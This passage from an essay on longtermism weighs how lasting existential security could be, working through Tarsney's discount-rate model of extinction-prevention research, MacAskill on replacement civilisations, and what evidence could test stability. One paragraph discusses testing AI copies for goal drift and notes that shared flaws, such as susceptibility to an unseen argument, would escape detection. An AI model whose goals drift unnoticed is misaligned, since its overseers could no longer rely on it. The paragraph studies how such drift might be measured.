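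Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that its members endorse, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. It could first fix a handful of rules, such as a ban on the most destructive weapons, and leave the rest open for centuries. This seems the most attractive version of existential security. But a society that can vote to change its rules can also vote to abandon its safeguards, so λ can't be zero unless voters are unable to repeal the ban.

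### Events that erase the benefit

Even a small remaining chance of disruption can greatly reduce the value of averting a catastrophe today. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research to prevent an existential catastrophe would slightly raise the chance that a civilisation exists in the year 3022. For the research, he counts only benefits after that date.

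He estimates the effect of the research from its share of human effort. The money pays for about 20,000 hours of work, while humanity will work about 10^16 hours in the next thousand years. He puts the gain in the chance of survival at 2 in 100 trillion, which is the research's share if all of humanity's work together could raise that chance by one percentage point.

Rare events can then cancel the gain. Some, such as a war or vacuum decay, destroy the civilisation. Others bring a civilisation into a region where humanity has died out, perhaps because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the earlier danger. Their combined rate, r, acts as a discount rate on the value of later years.

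In one version of the model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so the value of each year grows with the cube of time. The research is then the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century, according to a note in the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. If settlement starts 500 years later, the threshold falls only to 0.000133.

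The threshold changes so little because, with cubic growth, the value of the research varies with 1/r⁴. At twice the threshold the research is worth a sixteenth as much as the health programmes, and at a tenth of the threshold it is worth 10,000 times as much. If $1 million achieved a tenth of what Tarsney assumes, the threshold would drop only to about 0.0076% a year. He notes that other published estimates imply effects from about 3 times to 5 million times his own. Even the highest would raise the threshold only to about 0.6% a year.

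The other version keeps humanity on Earth with no further growth. If, for illustration, 10 billion people each enjoy one healthy year every year, then on Tarsney's estimate of the money's effect, r would have to be below 1 in 50 million a year for the research to be the better choice. Natural risk could be too high for that, since its upper limit is 1 in 870,000 a year. But the threshold here rises in proportion to the money's effect, so the higher estimates of that effect would reverse the result. The returns to spending therefore matter as much as the floor in this version. Tarsney's comparison also leaves out the lives saved in the next thousand years, on which Shulman and Thornley base their case.

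Even a risk floor of zero would be worth less if another civilisation would eventually replace ours. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50%. If these replacement civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than people usually suppose.

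### What evidence could test

Engineers can already test error correction, and it works. Researchers could also run many copies of an AI system and see how often its goals change. If 1,000 copies ran for a year without any change, the researchers could be 95% confident that the yearly rate for each copy was below 0.3%. They would learn little about a flaw that all the copies shared, such as a vulnerability to an argument that none of them had encountered. To show directly that shared failures happen less than once in a million years, they would have to watch the system for about 3 million years. Simulations could test some rare situations sooner, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that others would be too long or too complex to simulate.

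The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, which suggests that rulers who never died could make a regime much more stable. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power for other reasons, so the argument about lasting regimes depends more on automated armies and police than on immortality.

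A colony that survived for decades without supplies from Earth would show that settlements can sustain themselves, but not that they would fail independently of one another. Scientists can measure how cheap and easy it becomes to make dangerous pathogens, which is relevant to the vulnerable world hypothesis, but they can't rule out a more dangerous future invention.

Predictions about λ over thousands of centuries have no track record. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead, and the evidence on shorter-range forecasts shows that they become less accurate as the time horizon lengthens.
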